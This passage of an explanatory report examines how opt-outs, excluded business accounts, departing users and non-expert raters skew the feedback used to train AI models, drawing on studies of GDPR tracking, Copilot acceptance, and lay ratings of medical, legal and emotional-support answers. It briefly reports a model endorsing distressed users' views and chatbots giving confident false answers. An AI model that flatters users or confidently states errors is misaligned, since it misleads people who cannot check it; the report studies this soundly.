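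These surveys don't show whether experts are more likely to opt out. The nearest evidence comes from online advertising. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) examines a programme that let people refuse targeted ads. Only 0.23% of American ad impressions came from users who had opted out, and these users tended to be more technologically sophisticated.

We can infer little about pharmacists from this finding, but it may matter more for coding assistants, because many of the best programmers could be among the people who find and understand a privacy setting. If they opted out as rarely as the people in the advertising study, the loss would be negligible. But they might opt out much more often because Copilot handles their own code.

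Default settings can also change whose data a company collects. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2023) reports an experiment in which people valued their Facebook data 14–22% less when sharing was the default than when they had to opt in. If a sharing default mainly sways people who already cared little about privacy, the company gets more data from a group it already had plenty of. The sample becomes more representative if nearly everyone accepts the default, because it then includes people who care about privacy.

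OpenAI's data-sharing setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default, according to the company's *What if I want to keep my history on*. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Anthropic required users to opt in explicitly until September 2025. Sharing by default probably brings in data from many experts who would never have volunteered it, provided they use personal accounts. It can't bring in data from experts whose employers have bought a plan that excludes it, so business contracts may well remove more expert data than individual opt-outs do.

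### When European web users could refuse tracking

The best evidence on how opt-outs affect a company's data comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018 and required websites to get consent before tracking visitors. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied an advertising company that worked with online travel agencies. The company used cookies, small files that identify a browser, to track visitors and predict who was likely to buy from the site they were on. It showed the rest advertisements for rival agencies. If a visitor refused consent, the company received no data about them.

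Aridor and colleagues compared travel sites in five European countries with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia, before and after the law took effect. The number of cookies the company saw in Europe fell by about 12.5% relative to the other countries. The remaining cookies were about 8% more likely to reappear four weeks later, so the people left in the data were easier to track. They also seemed more valuable to advertisers, who gradually raised their bids by around 12%.

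This is partly because some privacy-conscious people had previously blocked or deleted cookies, so the company had mistaken each of them for several new visitors who searched once and never returned. Under the new law they could refuse tracking, which removed them from the data.

Suppose five people click on an advertisement and three of them buy a ticket, but one of the buyers blocks cookies. The advertiser can't connect her purchase to her click, so it counts two sales from five clicks, or 40%. If she instead opts out and disappears from the data, it counts two sales from four clicks, or 50%. The advertisement appears more effective, though nobody has changed what they buy. Aridor and colleagues also found weaker evidence that people were more willing to consent on sites they used often, which would leave a larger share of regular customers in the data.

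The company's algorithm did not become significantly worse at separating buyers from non-buyers. One measure of error rose, but probably because buyers made up a larger share of the remaining visitors and the algorithm had not yet adjusted. A company can therefore lose many people from its data and still learn what it needs from the rest. The study is limited because its data did not include individual refusals and ended about two months after the law took effect, and because some sites did not comply at first.

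There are two reasons to expect less reassuring results for chatbots. First, a thumbs-up on a dosing answer is a judgement whose accuracy depends on what the user knows, whereas a ticket purchase is a fact regardless of who makes it. If the best judges opt out, the remaining labels become fewer and less reliable. Second, the advertising company showed no advertisements to people who refused consent, so it didn't need to predict what they would do. But GitHub still has to serve the Business customers whose data it excludes, and their work may differ from that of the people it learns from.

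### Employees as a source of professional feedback

GitHub does train on data from one large group of professionals, Microsoft employees. It built its first Copilot models from public data and hand-crafted code samples, then began adding the employees' interaction data in the year before it announced the new policy. GitHub reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. It also planned to add data from its own employees.

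This is good evidence that a coding model can still get professional feedback when business customers are excluded. Microsoft can allow training on its employees' work without asking outside customers to expose confidential code. However, GitHub gives no figures for the improvement, and a higher acceptance rate shows only that programmers accepted more of the suggestions. GitHub also doesn't separate the effect of the employees' expertise from the effect of having more real-world data.

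Microsoft's employees are unlikely to cover every kind of programming. They may know a lot about cloud services but much less about software for hospital pharmacies. GitHub argues that data from more users would help its models with a wider range of work. The approach would be harder to copy in fields outside software, because AI companies employ many programmers but few pharmacists. OpenAI, for example, has to pay physicians for medical judgement.

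### How much expertise the exclusions remove

The type of plan is only a rough sign of expertise. A company may buy Business licences for its trainees as well as its best engineers, and a leading specialist who works for herself may pay for Pro. One person may also have both kinds of account and know far more about the work she does on one of them.

Suppose that 1,000 programmers use a coding assistant and 300 of them are experts in the code they work on. If 60% of the experts and 30% of the others have business plans that bar training on their data, the company can train on data from 120 experts and 490 others. Experts make up 30% of users but only about 20% of the people in the training data. If instead 30% of the experts and 60% of the others have business plans, the company can train on data from 210 experts and 280 others, and the experts' share rises to about 43%.

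No published data show which case is closer to reality. GitHub, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would need to report how many experts use each type of plan, how many opt out, and how much data each group contributes, since one programmer may accept a thousand suggestions in the time another accepts ten. Business contracts probably reduce experts' share of the data in fields where most professional work is confidential, such as medicine. For programming, where many experts work on public code and Microsoft supplies data from its own staff, even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

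## What usage data shows after dissatisfied users have gone

Current usage data leaves out people who have stopped using a product. People who disliked the product were more likely to leave, so averages over current users tend to make it look better than it is. This is called survivorship bias.

### Abraham Wald's missing planes

In the popular story, American commanders in 1943 planned to armour the fuselages of their bombers because returning planes had many holes there and few around the engines. The mathematician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there had not returned. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found good evidence for the reasoning but very little for the dramatic details. A colleague of Wald's did later recall that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Wald's own memoranda are highly technical and record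 no confrontation with commanders, though in one he notes that the results could guide the placing of armour.

The memoranda, published as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), show how to estimate what happened to the lost planes. Suppose that 400 planes fly out and 380 return, 320 of them undamaged. Of the other 60, 32 have one hit, 20 have two, four have three, two have four and two have five. Wald imagined the enemy firing dummy bullets, so that all 80 planes that were hit would come home. If a plane survives each real hit with probability q, the 32 planes with one hit are what remains of 32/q, the 20 with two hits are what remains of 20/q², and so on. The full numbers must add up to 80:

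32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit has about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down.

In another invented example, engines should have taken 24.8% of the hits from 20-mm cannon, judging by the area they exposed from the front. On the returning planes, they had taken only seven of the 50 hits, or 14%. Wald estimated that a 20-mm shell in the engine destroyed the plane 53% of the time.

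Wald could do this because he took the number of planes in combat as known, could work out where shells were likely to hit, and assumed that enemy fire had downed every missing plane. A chatbot company also knows how many people signed up. But users who leave may have finished a degree, changed jobs, switched to a rival or noticed a dangerous mistake, so the company can't tell from their absence why they left.

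### Satisfaction among active users

Suppose a company surveys 1,000 people who ask its chatbot about medicines. The 800 patients give it 8 out of 10 on average, and the 200 pharmacists, who notice more of its errors, give it 4. The overall average is 7.2. Over the next six months, 150 of the pharmacists leave, and nobody joins or changes their mind. The average among active users rises to about 7.8, though the answers are no better.

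The size of the change follows a simple rule:

rise in average = (leavers ÷ stayers) × (old average − leavers' average)

Here that is 150/850 × (7.2 − 4), or about 0.56. A growing company might not notice that the pharmacists had left, because enough new patients could join to raise the total number of users.

If the people who leave are more satisfied than average, average satisfaction among the remaining users falls. For example, a student who loved the chatbot may stop using it after her exams. Similarly, in METR's experiment, the developers keenest on AI were the ones who withheld tasks or stayed away.

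### Why an abandoned conversation is hard to read

The company could look for conversations that stop abruptly to spot dissatisfied users earlier, but some of those users may have got what they needed. Search engines used to treat a search with no click and no follow-up as a failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) pointed out in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* that someone who types "1 USD in GBP" can read the answer on the results page and leave satisfied.

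The three Google researchers sampled searches after which the user clicked nothing and did not search again for 24 hours. They judged which ones an ideal results page could have answered without a click. On mobile phones, the share ranged from 32.3% in Japan to 54.8% in the United States. On computers, it ranged from 19.0% to 31.8% in the same two countries. These are upper limits, because the pages Google actually returned did not always meet the need. The researchers thought they clearly or possibly had in 70% of those mobile searches and 56% of those on computers. They had to guess, because the logs did not record what users wanted or whether they found it.

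It is harder to guess whether a chatbot user left satisfied, because a reply normally contains the whole answer and there is nothing to click. Three people might ask how to take methotrexate for arthritis, be wrongly told to take it daily, an error that could kill a patient, and close the tab. One is a patient who believes the reply, another is a carer who gives up because it is too long, and the third is a pharmacist who sees the error. Their logs could look identical. A reviewer who checked only whether the reply addressed the question would count all three conversations as successes.

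### What users write before they stop

Some dissatisfied users complain before they leave. For *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates (10,536 messages) and used GPT-4o to label each message. They then tested how the content of one week's messages predicted the amount of use in the next. An increase of one standard deviation in frustrated messages was associated with about 12 fewer interactions the following week, with the other measures held constant. Rephrasing a failed prompt had a similar association. Apologies from ChatGPT were associated with about 31 more interactions, the largest increase for any measure.

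The drop after frustration is useful evidence that unhappy users become less visible in the data. But a deadline could also cause a frustrated week followed by a quiet one, and using ChatGPT less is not the same as quitting. In the study's second analysis, of how long students kept using ChatGPT, wrong or inconsistent answers were associated with longer use, which seems to conflict with the first result. However, each record ended when the student donated it, so this analysis can't show who quit. It also fitted 23 measures of behaviour to only 36 students, which makes its estimates fragile.

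One student spent much of a 141-turn session testing ChatGPT's errors. A company might mistake the session's length for enthusiasm. At one point ChatGPT rejected a valid variable name in the programming language R, the student replied "its fine its right", and ChatGPT responded as if the correction were praise. Software that searches for complaints could easily make the same mistake.

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) measured how well software can detect dissatisfaction from a user's next message. They used 107 English conversations from Kim and colleagues' dataset, in which users themselves marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% directly followed such an answer. Each detector ranked the messages by how likely they were to signal dissatisfaction. Its score is roughly the share of its flags that were correct, averaged over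 stricter and looser cut-offs, so random guessing would score 17.8%.

The best detector scored 33.2%, well above chance but far too low to identify individual unhappy users reliably. One small model scored 33.1% when it read only the user's next message and 32.0% when it read only ChatGPT's answer, so the user's words added very little in that case. Some dissatisfied users wrote nothing more revealing than "SHORTER" or "5 more".

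Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to search a much larger set of conversations and found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 and signs of satisfaction in 5,447. But GPT-4's labels matched human readers' labels less closely for dissatisfaction (0.50) than for satisfaction (0.69), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Both methods work only if the user writes something after the bad answer. A pharmacist who reads "daily" and closes the tab leaves no reply to analyse, and if she never comes back, there will be no later message either.

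### Acceptance rates for code

Makers of coding assistants record the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. Programmers who have switched the assistant off see no suggestions, so they don't affect this share. Their absence may matter, since *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions came disproportionately from developers who had accepted a larger share in the past.

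Suppose 50 programmers accept 40% of a coding assistant's suggestions, another 50 accept 10%, and everyone sees the same number of suggestions. The overall acceptance rate is 25%. If 30 of the choosier programmers switch the assistant off, the rate rises to about 31% without any improvement in the suggested code.

It is less clear whether experienced programmers are the ones who leave. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Microsoft developers who had been at the company longer than the median were less likely to try GitHub Copilot (72.1% against 81.6%) and less likely to keep using it after the first month. They accepted 24.3% of its suggestions, compared with 25.4% for newer staff, but this difference could be due to chance.

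The direction fits survivorship bias, but the effect would be tiny. If the two groups saw equal numbers of suggestions and every long-serving developer left, the acceptance rate would rise by only about half a percentage point. Developers who had completed more work before the experiment also accepted a smaller share of suggestions (24.2% against 25.9%, a statistically significant difference), yet they were, if anything, more likely to keep using Copilot. Neither time at a company nor amount of work directly measures expertise, but the result suggests that the most critical users do not always leave.

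A programmer may also accept a suggestion to try it out. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,831 accepted suggestions from 1,141 developers, who abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. Developers mostly either kept a suggestion nearly whole or deleted it. Later edits are an unreliable record of errors, however, because in 56% of the saved versions the developer was changing what the code did, for example by adding a feature. Another 14% improved the code's quality, a category that includes fixing syntax errors. The dataset also included only people who had accepted at least one suggestion, so it left out anyone who rejected them all.

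*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) found that of 452 autocomplete suggestions programmers had accepted, only 13.7% survived intact in the finished work and 62.2% were gone. Writers kept 92.8% of the text that AI had inserted, and deleted it less often than their own. One possible reason is that running a program exposes its faults, while nothing forces a writer to check a paragraph. The two groups also differed in other ways, including the length of the suggestions they saw, so the comparison can't establish the cause. It is still a reason to trust retention less as a measure of quality for prose, where an error such as a wrong dose in a leaflet will stay unless someone who knows the drug reads it.

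Researchers can separate good acceptances from bad ones by planting errors in suggestions. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), some suggestions were deliberately wrong, so accepting one was a known mistake. On average, participants accepted 18.4 suggestions and modified accepted code 17.7 times, with wide differences between people. Most of that rework would not show up in a count of acceptances alone.

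### Success by length of membership

Companies can also compare the success of new and long-standing users. This comparison leaves out people who joined a year ago and have since left. If those who stayed do better than new users, the company may conclude that users learn to get more from the product, even though the difference could come from who left.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people start using a chatbot in January. Half of them get a useful result in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 40%, for an average of 60%. By June, 45 of the first group remain but only 15 of the second. The average among these 60 people is 70%, though nobody has become better at using the chatbot.

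Users also change with practice. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant, found that the share of suggested code lines that ended up in participants' programs rose from 39% in the first task to 58% in the second and 66% in the third. The paper suggests that participants had grown more confident in the tool, which could mean they checked its suggestions less, but the later tasks may simply have suited it better. In ordinary use, the average can rise both because users learn and because dissatisfied users leave, and early users may have been unusually keen or skilled from the start.

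### A/B tests and heavy users

An A/B test, such as the one OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update, misses people who have already left and is less likely to include people who visit rarely. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) gives the example of a website with 100 users who visit every day and 100 who each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, and two-thirds of them are daily users, compared with half of all users.

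This can reverse a result. Suppose a new version raises daily users' satisfaction by 6 points and lowers occasional users' satisfaction by 10. Average satisfaction across all 200 people falls by 2 points, but the one-day test shows a rise of 0.7. A second day would add about 25 more occasional users, and the result would be a fall of 0.9.

Real websites have many people who visit far less often than that, so the bias fades more slowly. The paper shows that, under mild conditions, doubling the length of a test only halves the bias. Someone with a one-in-30 chance of visiting each day has about a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week test. A pharmacist who uses a chatbot only for an occasional leaflet would therefore be under-represented, while a programmer who works with a coding agent all day would be over-represented. The bias thus gives experts too little weight in some fields and too much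 in others.

### Checks a company can run

A company can avoid much of this by following a fixed cohort, such as everyone who joined in January, and keeping all of them in the denominator. In the membership example, it would look up the January results of the 60 people still active in June. They were already succeeding 70% of the time, so the apparent learning disappears. Similarly, if a new version drives out its harshest critics during an A/B test, the company should still count them in the group it assigned them to.

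The company should also count leavers separately by subject and, where it knows users' professions, by profession, so that a pharmacist who stops asking about drugs but still asks about other subjects counts as a leaver on drugs. In the satisfaction example, carrying forward the last rating from each of the 150 departed pharmacists would return the average to 7.2. The company has to choose carefully how long an absence counts as leaving, because someone who visits once a month will look like a leaver after three quiet weeks.

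To investigate why users left, rather than just how many, a company can compare their last sessions with those of users who stayed, matched by week, subject and length of membership. An expert in the subject would then check the answers without knowing which group received them. If 12% of the answers about drugs given to leavers in their last sessions contained a dosing error, compared with 4% of those given to stayers, errors would be a plausible reason for leaving. Similar rates would point towards price, a rival product or changed needs, though an error from months earlier could still have started the decline in use. The company can make this comparison only where it is allowed to read the conversations, which rules out many business accounts.

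## Which errors less expert raters miss

When pharmacists stop rating a chatbot's answers about drugs, the damage depends on the remaining raters' detection rate, which is the share of errors they notice. Experts' advantage varies with the type of error, because any attentive reader can spot some errors, while others look like good answers to anyone without the right training.

### Confident wording hides errors

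*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early comparison. The researchers hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to check 1,500 AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some of these sound authoritative and others cautious and unsure. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

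The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers, and the gap was wider when the answer sounded assertive. The crowdworkers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, probably because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

The researchers weren't specialists in the subjects of these texts. They were simply more careful, so the comparison mostly measures what extra effort adds.

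In a separate test, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 answers and another group gave each answer an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A single rating can therefore hide errors that people would report if asked about them directly. General impressions also affected judgements of fact. Crowdworkers were more likely to call an answer factually wrong when it answered a different question, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request.

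### What it takes to see an error

Raters can catch some errors just by reading, such as a summary that contradicts the article next to it. Paid raters often seem to miss even these errors. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports almost no correlation between experts' and crowdworkers' scores in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that both groups rated. The experts' scores depended on which system had written the summary, whereas the crowdworkers' scores varied mainly with the article it summarised.

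*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives the agreement between crowdworkers and experts on each criterion, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, and −0.35, worse than chance, for consistency, which covers whether the summary's facts match the article. Part of the gap comes from how the two groups used the rating scale. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied. But a company still learns little about a particular summary from someone who gives nearly everything a 4.

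Comparing a summary with an article requires no special qualification, so these crowdworkers probably lacked time or motivation more than knowledge. A company might fix that with better pay or attention checks, but it has less control over volunteers who give a quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down before moving on.

Other errors are easy to find for anyone willing to check. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people comparing answers by AI systems that search the web. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations. To test whether the citations had to be relevant, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim attached to it.

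They then added these counts to the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that relates scores to votes. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. If two answers are otherwise equal, a lead of one scaled unit on either count predicts about 57% of the votes. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost the same gain in votes as supporting ones.

This is only a correlation, and voters may have liked the answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that many voters didn't open the cited pages, though they could have. Readers may take a citation, like a confident tone, as a sign that the claim is sound. Even without clicking the link, an expert may know, for example, that a cited trial tested a different drug.

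Errors are hardest to see when spotting them requires background knowledge. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how specialists tested a system that answers questions about academic papers. One specialist noticed that an answer was inconsistent because it didn't account for two states being mutually exclusive. A reader from another field would have no reason to see a contradiction.

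The background needed to spot an error needn't be academic. In *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in AI-written stories, ideas and advice. One story set in Bangladesh put its character in a coffee shop, where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another presented jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where it is associated with funerals and ceremonies. Of the errors these readers found, 46.5% involved things like connotation, context or tone, which are hard to look up. The study had no foreign readers for comparison, but they would probably have missed the error about jasmine.

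For many factual errors, expertise helps less in checking an answer than in recognizing that it needs checking. If a chatbot wrongly recommends a daily dose of methotrexate, a pharmacist would doubt it immediately. A patient could find the right schedule in a leaflet within minutes, but only if something made her doubt the answer.

### Medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how lay people judge medical answers. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and generated new answers with GPT-3, an early language model. Four physicians first rated the accuracy of the AI's answers. In the second of three experiments, 96 lay people each read ten questions, each with an answer from either a doctor or the AI, and judged whether each answer was valid without knowing its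 source.

They accepted 95% of the AI's high-accuracy answers and 87% of its low-accuracy ones, which the physicians had doubts about. They accepted 81% of the doctors' answers, which they found harder to understand. They were about as willing to follow the AI's low-accuracy advice as the doctors'.

These figures probably make lay people look worse than they were. An answer could count as low-accuracy when most of the physicians had said "maybe" and none had said "no", so some of these answers may have contained no clear error, and the lay participants may have been right to accept them. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy.

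*But it sounded confident* reports that lay people's reactions to a chatbot's bad medical advice varied considerably between scenarios. Participants mostly agreed with accurate advice. They were highly sceptical of inaccurate advice in some scenarios, but in others many of them agreed with it. A single detection rate for lay people would hide this variation.

Patients can also rate chatbot replies harshly. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. When the message concerned a medical decision, the panel rated the chatbot's reply not trustworthy or only slightly trustworthy in 49% of ratings, compared with 7% for physicians' replies. Trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly for patient education. The ratings don't show how many of the distrusted replies were wrong. But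 the panel also found the chatbot's replies about decisions less complete, and a patient needs no medical training to notice that a reply doesn't answer her whole question. She would find it much harder to notice a wrong dose in a complete and confident reply.

Even among physicians, those with more experience don't always report more errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians assessed the same 70 ChatGPT 3.5 answers to real questions that a German hospital's drug information centre had received. A specialist with 23 years' experience reported factual errors in 56% of the answers, a physician with four years' experience in 33%, and one with a single year in 46%. All three thought the centre's own answers were better. There was only one physician at each level, so the differences may reflect how strict each person was, and some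 reported errors may not have been errors.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that individual annotators of medical answers were likely to miss factual errors that an adjudicator later confirmed. It also reports signs of the same problem in MedExpert, another dataset of medical answers, though some of the additional errors there were arguably outside what the annotators had meant to mark. If the reference list in another comparison leaves out the subtlest errors, and lay raters miss those too, the lay raters' detection rate will look higher than it is.

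GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5 are long out of date, so the error rates in these studies don't apply to current chatbots. People's ability to notice a wrong dose has probably changed much less.

### Legal advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 people living in the UK. Lawyers and ChatGPT had each answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. In the first experiment, the 50 participants who didn't know the source rated their confidence in acting on the advice at 7.23 out of 9 for ChatGPT and 6.74 for the lawyers. A repeat with 78 new participants gave 7.08 and 6.82. Among another 50 people who knew who had written each answer, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

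The researchers didn't have the advice graded for correctness, so the results don't show that people preferred legally worse advice. But one question illustrates how hard it would be for them to spot a legal error. A homeowner wrote that the council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless special restrictions apply, such as those for listed buildings or conservation areas. Both answers cited legislation and were worded confidently. The homeowner could have looked up the rules, but he would first have had to suspect that the council might be wrong.

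In the third experiment, 110 people did better than chance at telling ChatGPT's advice from the lawyers'. Lay people can therefore notice differences in how advice is written without knowing which version to trust.

### Emotional support

Less expert raters can still miss errors when they are told what to look for. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's responses to people who had described their troubles on Reddit. A response can comfort someone who feels betrayed by a friend without agreeing that the friend meant to hurt them. The researchers call such agreement endorsement, and they worry that it could reinforce a distressing interpretation of events. Two raters from a university counselling programme and 94 lay people used versions of the same checklist to look for endorsement and other behaviours.

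Both trained raters marked endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of them (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Lay raters caught 86% of the comforting behaviour. Their main problem with endorsement was missing it, and they seldom reported it where both trained raters thought there was none.

Lay raters' general ratings were even less informative. The model endorsed people's views more often when told to act as a friend than when told to act as a therapist, but lay raters found the two versions about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). A company that collected only thumbs-up ratings would have seen little sign of the difference.

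Endorsement isn't always a mistake, since someone whose landlord has cheated them may be right to feel wronged. The two trained raters also agreed only moderately on endorsement (0.40), so the detection rate covers only the cases clear enough for both to mark.

### Correct answers, false answers and refusals

Lay ratings still carry some information about accuracy. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 American adults each saw 18 questions with an AI's responses. Some answers were correct, and others were hallucinations that the researchers had deliberately generated to be plausible but false. In four of the five versions of the experiment, the AI also refused to answer two or four questions.

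Participants rated correct answers about 0.8 points higher than hallucinations for accuracy, on a five-point scale, and about 0.75 points higher for satisfaction. So a company that used these satisfaction ratings to choose between a correct answer and a false one would tend to choose the correct one.

The same ratings would be misleading if the choice were between a false answer and a refusal. Participants gave refusals the lowest satisfaction scores, about 1.2 out of 5 when the AI gave no reason. An explanation raised the score to 1.91 when refusals were rare, still below the score for hallucinations. On average, participants recognised that the hallucinations were less accurate than the correct answers but still preferred them to getting no answer, so a failure to notice errors does not fully explain the scores. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had also marked down refusals more than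 factual errors.

The questions covered subjects such as health, law and finance, but they came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Many participants may already have known the right answers, and they would have had less knowledge to draw on for a question about methotrexate. People with a relatively low need for definite answers were also better at separating true answers from false ones, with an accuracy gap of 0.93 points, compared with 0.72 among those with a high need.

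### Errors of fact and differences of taste

One way to tell whether a rater's preference is a mistake is to ask whether she would change it if she knew what an expert knows. A patient who prefers an answer with a dangerous dose has made a mistake, because she would change her vote if she learned that the dose could kill her. A reader who prefers a sentimental story hasn't made one, and might still enjoy the story after a novelist explained why a metaphor in it is stale.

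Trained and untrained readers have different tastes in fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 people with training from creative-writing master's programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. The readers compared pairs of passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, one by a trained writer and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. When the AI models had only a prompt, the trained readers judged the AI's passage better written about a quarter of the time, while general readers chose it about 57% of the time.

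The trained readers agreed with one another moderately well about quality (0.41), while general readers barely agreed (0.08). This agreement doesn't make the trained readers right, because people who took similar courses may have learned to like similar prose. But the trained readers weren't simply hostile to machine writing, since they preferred ChatGPT's passages 58% of the time after the researchers had trained it further on an author's complete works. General readers preferred those passages 70% of the time.

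Experts are better placed to judge some literary questions than others. The readers also judged which passage came closer to the author's style, and someone who has never read the South Korean novelist Han Kang would struggle to recognise an imitation of her. When the AI passages came from prompted models, the trained readers strongly favoured the human-written imitations, while general readers had no clear preference.

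Users also know things that experts don't, such as why they asked. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons that *Search Arena*'s users had voted on. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Users' mistakes may explain some of the disagreement, but a user who wanted a quick recommendation may have had good reason to reject the more thorough answer.

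If pharmacists stop rating answers about doses, the remaining raters may favour answers they would reject if they understood them. The problem may be smaller for stories, since ratings without novelists could still be a fair guide to what most customers enjoy.

### How often experts disagree

Experts can disagree with each other, so their judgement isn't a single standard that other raters fall short of. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time.

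For a cleaner comparison, Jha kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups still reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. The true rate of reversals is probably higher, because pairs that split neither group are likely to be easier.

Much of the gap between experts and crowdworkers in these reversals may be no more than the usual difference between any two groups of raters. In Jha's second dataset, two knowledgeable groups, the creators of a benchmark and a group of recruited experts, judged the same answers. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, they chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, almost as often as the experts and crowdworkers did in MultiPref. The comparison is rough because the datasets cover different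 tasks and models.

Despite these reversals, MultiPref's six models ranked in the same order whether Jha used the experts' votes or the crowdworkers'. That was partly luck, since most of the models were far enough apart that switching groups didn't change their order. Jha estimates that switching would change the order of at least two models in 86% of ten-model rankings. A reward model learns from individual votes, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that those votes are good training data.

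How much experts agree depends heavily on the question. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated 200 conversations in which one person offered support to another. The experts agreed closely on how much practical advice a reply contained (0.77), but poorly on how well it showed understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). They tended to agree when they could point to particular words, but not when they had to guess at someone's intentions.

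Crowdworkers were less reliable overall. How often they agreed with the experts on a question was only weakly correlated with how often the experts agreed with one another (0.17). If crowdworkers had struggled only with questions that were unclear to everyone, the correlation should have been much higher.

Disagreement can also reflect deeper knowledge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers evaluated AI-written answers either near their speciality or within it, then reviewed cases in which an AI judge had disagreed with them. They were more likely to accept that the AI judge was right when the topic was only near their speciality, and more likely to decide that both verdicts were defensible when it was within their speciality. Specialists may know of more than one reasonable answer, so forcing them to pick a winner can lose part of what they know.

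### When a crowd can replace an expert

In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) argue that large groups of non-experts are a viable alternative to experts for labelling data. In one task, 15 crowdworkers read each of 975 sentences from medical abstracts and chose the relation between two terms, such as a drug that treats a disease or causes a symptom. The researchers kept the full split of votes because disagreement may indicate an ambiguous sentence. Across several tasks, label quality improved as they added workers, then levelled off. Their reference answers combined expert and crowd judgements, which may have favoured the crowd somewhat.

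Adding people makes a majority vote more accurate only if each person is more likely than not to be right. Suppose 15 people independently decide whether an answer contains an error. If each has a 60% chance of noticing it, the majority will catch it 79% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will catch it only 21% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. If only one person in ten would notice that an answer mistakenly recommends a daily dose of methotrexate, a majority of 15 will almost never report it.

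This helps explain why a crowd can label medical sentences but can't check medical advice. A sentence usually contains the evidence for the relation it describes, so a careful reader can probably label it correctly. To recognize a wrong dose, a rater needs evidence from outside the answer. Recording how the votes split would preserve a lone pharmacist's objection, but the objection would look the same as a careless click.

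Crowds don't always match trained people, even at labelling text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 Americans each labelled 20 texts from published studies, and they agreed with the studies' human coders less than those coders agreed with one another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* cites earlier research on machine translation in which experts' and crowdworkers' ratings diverged, and different evaluation methods ranked the systems differently.

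### Credentials and skill

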